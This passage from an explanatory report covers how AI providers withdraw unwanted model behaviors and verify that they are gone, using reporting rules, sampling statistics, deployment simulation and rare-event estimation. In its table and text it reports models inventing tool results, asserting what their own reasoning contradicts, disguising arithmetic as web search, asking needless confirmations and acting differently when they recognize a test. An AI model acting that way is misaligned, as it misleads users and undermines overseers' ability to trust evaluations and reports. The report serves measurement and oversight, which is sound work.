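| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, then every 4 weeks | No fixed time | Voluntary |
| AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 93) | – | No deadline in the article | In force |
| AI Act, AI Office rulings on products | – | "A reasonable period" | In force |
| AI Act, national orders (Article 79) | – | At most 15 working days after the order | In force |
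| AI Act, high-risk systems (Articles 20 and 73) | 2 to 15 days | "Immediately" | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours or 15 days | No fixed time | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No fixed time | From January 2027 |

Companies have sometimes suppressed a behavior faster than these rules would require them to report it. xAI turned off Grok 16 hours after the faulty prompt went live in July 2025, and OpenAI finished most of its GPT-4o rollback on the fifth day after the update began. These failures might not have counted as serious incidents, because the rules mainly address harms far more severe than flattery or offensive posts.

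A quick repair can also destroy evidence. Once the EU's rules on incidents involving high-risk systems take effect, they will limit how a provider may alter a system before informing the authorities, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. A provider can prepare by saving the faulty weights, prompts and settings before replacing them. Authorities will have seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures.

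Regulators can move faster when a company needs their permission to operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles could restrict Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026 because Waymo needs the department's permit to carry passengers there without a driver. An AI company needs no comparable permit to run a chatbot, so a regulator usually has to show that the company broke a rule.

### Orders to delete a model

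The US Federal Trade Commission has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models, with a deadline set in each order. In 2021, it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the models and algorithms it built with users' photos and videos. The agency accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos after people closed their accounts. These orders deal with data that a company obtained or used unlawfully, so they don't help much against a model that simply behaves badly.

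Deleting a model certainly removes the behavior from the copies a company holds. It also removes everything else the model can do, which matters more for a general chatbot than for a face recognition tool. Deletion doesn't affect copies that other people have downloaded or models they have trained on the deleted model's answers.

### What companies promise

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Nine of the frameworks include conditions for halting deployment: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

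METR describes these frameworks as commitments to stop deploying a model if a dangerous ability emerges before suitable protections are ready. They mostly concern the decision to launch. A company that finds a problem afterwards has to decide how to apply them to a model that people already depend on. METR lists nine common elements, and none is a time limit for taking a model out of service. The frameworks also focus on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they would not have covered most of the incidents where companies had to withdraw a behavior.

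It is easier to find out who approves a release than who can order a withdrawal. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to a report by The Information quoted on Slashdot. The WizardLM 2 team published its model without completing the required testing, so such a rule works only if staff cannot publish without approval. The EU's code requires companies that sign it to describe how they divide responsibility for managing serious risks, but lets them choose who is responsible.

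For copies on its own servers, a company could reasonably name the people on call who may turn off a feature and promise to do so within an hour of their decision, since a settings change can reach a whole network in minutes. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal for fallback systems would make this promise easier to keep, because critical customers would have something else to use. It would be much harder to guarantee a date for removing the cause of the behavior from the weights, because the company may not have found the cause yet. For weights that other people have downloaded, the company can only promise to stop distributing them itself.

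## How can anyone tell that a behavior is gone?

A provider that has restored an older model, edited a prompt or retrained the weights still has to check that the change worked. The obvious way is to collect responses and look for the behavior. If none shows it, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of responses and where they came from.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the behavior still occurs in a share p of responses. The chance that n independent responses contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

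(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Drug researchers use the same rule. A side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials may still exist, and 3/n gives an upper limit on its risk, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 responses without the behavior. At that rate, a service that gives a billion responses a day could still produce 10,000 cases daily. To rule out more than one case a day, the provider would have to check 3 billion responses, three days of the service's output, and find no cases.

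A small test gives a high limit even if the true rate is zero, so the limit is not an estimate of that rate. A single case among the 300,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 63,000, and prove that the behavior isn't gone.

A count of zero also depends on how thorough the search was, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* points out for medicine. For AI systems, another model often grades the responses. If the grader detects only 60% of cases, 300,000 responses without a flag put the upper limit on the behavior's rate at 3/(0.6 × 300,000), or 1 in 60,000. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would produce about 30 false alarms in a test of that size, and someone would have to read them all.

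The rule also assumes that the responses are independent. Suppose a tester sends 3,000 prompts 100 times each, and the behavior appears only with one kind of prompt, which makes up 1 in 10,000 user prompts. There is about a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 prompts is of that kind, and repeating them doesn't change that. For this behavior, the 300,000 responses provide little more evidence than one response to each prompt would.

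### Test prompts and live traffic

The limit applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample. Suppose a behavior occurs only late in long conversations, in 1 in 1,000 replies, and such replies make up a tenth of the traffic. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. A test with 300,000 single questions would produce no cases and give a limit of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the actual rate.

A random sample of live traffic avoids this problem because it reflects the mix of requests users send. OpenAI's goblin counts came from live traffic. But providers rarely sample from all of it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5 models. They left out enterprise accounts, the API, Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its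 models. Their counts would miss a behavior that occurs only in the excluded traffic.

The rate of misbehavior also varies on its own. Williams and colleagues found that it typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although edits to the system prompt may explain some of this. A provider that compares the week before a fix with the week after could mistake ordinary variation for success.

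Looking for a behavior that nobody has described yet takes more data than the 3/n rule implies, because a reviewer may not recognize a new pattern from one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a pattern once it had ten examples, and they allowed for as many as ten new patterns. With about 700,000 samples of live traffic, they could rule out rates down to about 1 in 35,000, compared with 1 in 233,000 under the 3/n rule.

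### Testing a fix on old conversations

Live traffic shows whether a fix worked only after users have received it. OpenAI's deployment simulation predicts the result before release. It takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. A grader counts the misbehavior in the new replies. After release, the same grader counts it in live traffic, so anyone with both counts can check the prediction.

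The table shows four of the 20 behaviors that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.4, measured in cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalized these forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the live results.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
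| Presenting as true what its own reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several GPT-5 models, the median forecast of a behavior's rate was off by a factor of 1.5. The simulation did best when a rate changed a lot, as it should after a fix. The rate of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation predicted the direction of 12. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before predicted 7. When a rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the previous model's rate was usually the better forecast. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer for only three of nine such behaviors.

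The worst forecasting error involved calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 had almost stopped doing this, but in live use the behavior became about three times as common. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, and fewer to changes in what users asked. A provider can reasonably release a fix based on such a forecast, but it still has to count cases afterwards.

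*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models may also act differently when they recognize a test, and that this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

Outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges in a companion post, but they can run the same simulation on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to tell a common behavior from a rare one, but not to confirm that a rate has fallen by half.

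### Behaviors too rare to count

OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 estimate low rates without collecting millions of responses.

One approach is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt which seems safe may still produce the behavior once in thousands of tries. They measure this probability for each prompt in a small set and look at how it rises among the riskiest prompts. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

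log(−log Q(n)) ≈ c − d × log n,

where c and d are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts. In practice, each tenfold increase in n shrinks the logarithm of Q by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces the behavior with probability 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Shrinking it by a quarter twice more gives 2.25 and then 1.69, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should produce the behavior about 2% of the time.

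A test of this forecasting method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When forecasts based on 900 prompts estimated the risk of the most dangerous prompt among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings tested, 72% were that accurate, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as real ones, so it can't correct for an unrepresentative test.

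Another approach makes the behavior more common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shift a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. They sample answers x from this version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model is to write it:

estimated rate = average of h(x) × P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x),

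where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated rate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the chance of seeing even one case would be about 5%.

The method matched the results of direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, including for flattery and made-up facts. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report a similar saving on a small model, also by using a less safe variant of it.

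Angell and colleagues also show that testing only one answer per prompt can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Innocuous rewording of a request could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one wording is weak evidence of a low rate for another.

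Calculating the weights requires the model's probabilities, which an outsider usually can't get for a commercial model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and answers. It scores each answer, for example by its length, keeps the prompts with the most extreme scores, generates similar prompts and repeats. If three rounds each keep the top tenth and 30% of the last group pass the final threshold, the estimated rate is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000.

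Researchers have used as few as 200 answers to estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long responses. But their prompts were random strings of word fragments, so the results help compare models but do not estimate rates in real use.

### Six kinds of evidence

Even a very low measured rate describes the system only as it is during the test, and a filter or a line in the prompt could be suppressing the behavior. Xu and colleagues list six kinds of evidence for claiming that a behavior has been removed, and counting cases mainly provides the first. The table applies all six to an invented support assistant that had learned to deny valid refunds.

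| Evidence | Question | A test for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Has the behavior stopped? | Submit thousands of valid claims and count the denials |
| Specificity | Did closely related behavior survive? | Submit invalid claims, which it should still deny |
| Utility | Does everything else still work? | Compare its other support work with the old version's |
| Robustness | Does it stay gone under pressure? | Argue with it, switch languages, remove the refund line from its prompt, or briefly retrain a copy |
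| Persistence | Does it stay gone over time? | Repeat the tests after each update |
| Completeness | Did the fix reach every place that could cause it? | Check the fine-tune, prompt, saved case notes and help articles |

An assistant that approves every claim would pass the first test and fail the second. Robustness tests matter because a model can easily pass a fixed list of questions. *Position* notes that paraphrasing a question or asking it in another language often brings back material that a model had apparently forgotten.

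Aggressive tests can produce false positives too. A persistent questioner may get a model to make up a "forgotten" secret. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend including secrets the model never learned, to see how often this happens. Relearning tests need a separate copy of the model because they change its weights, which would distort any later test.

Researchers neglect evidence of persistence and completeness. Xu and colleagues compared nine studies and benchmarks, all of which tested efficacy. Six did not test persistence, and the other three tested it only partially. Seven did not test completeness. Providers therefore have little published evidence on whether a removal lasts in a working product.

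### Paths tested and paths passed

To check completeness, the operator lists the paths by which the behavior could reappear, such as a saved note, a cached answer or a second agent that shares the same memory. Xu and colleagues propose reporting two numbers for this list. Each path gets a weight w. Let z be 1 if the operator has completed the tests on that path, and b be 1 if the path passed them all:

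tested = Σ w z / Σ w; passed = Σ w z b / Σ w.

If the operator tests seven of ten equally weighted paths and six pass, the share tested is 0.7 and the share of all paths that passed is 0.6. One path has failed, and the other three are untested. If the operator had tested only six paths and all had passed, both numbers would be 0.6. With only a single score of 0.6, a reader couldn't tell a known failure from a gap in testing.

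Neither number is the probability that the behavior is gone. The removal in the first example fails the standard, which requires every path to pass under every condition and at every time the operator has chosen to test. The operator also has to set the passing scores in advance and can't drop a failed path from the list.

An operator can easily inflate the scores without changing the system. Splitting one of the six successful paths into five produces a list of 14 paths, of which 11 are tested and 10 pass, and raises the scores to 0.79 and 0.71. Comparing two systems therefore requires the same list and weights for both. Even a perfect score covers only the paths that someone thought to list.

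### Retesting after later changes

A behavior that passes every test today can return when someone changes another part of the system.

| Event | How the behavior could return | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Its training data include the old model's answers | All the original tests, before release |
| A rebuilt search index | The rebuild reads a document that the deletion missed | Searches by meaning as well as by exact words |
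| A removed prompt line | The line was suppressing a tendency in the weights | The requests that first caused complaints |
| A restored backup | The backup is older than the fix | Whether the old records, prompts or settings are back |

Something similar happened in August 2025, when removing a workaround exposed a fault on Anthropic's servers. The right check would have been to test with the workaround switched off before removing it for everyone, although this might have missed such an intermittent fault.

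Most retests can be much smaller than the original test. If a behavior used to appear in 1% of responses to a set of requests and has returned at that rate, 300 new responses give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it has returned at a tenth of that rate, the same chance requires about 3,000 responses. A provider could run the small test after every change and the large one before each new model.

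A removed behavior sometimes returns for a legitimate reason. If a user deletes her address from an assistant's memory and later enters it again, the assistant should use it. Xu and colleagues suggest writing down in advance which kinds of reintroduction are allowed, so that testers don't count them as failures.

Restoring a backup can bring back deleted records, which is easy to overlook because the people restoring it are usually dealing with another emergency. The operator needs a list of past deletions, kept where the restore can't overwrite it, and has to repeat those deletions before the system goes back into service. The list should identify each record by a number, because including the contents would preserve a copy of what someone asked to delete.
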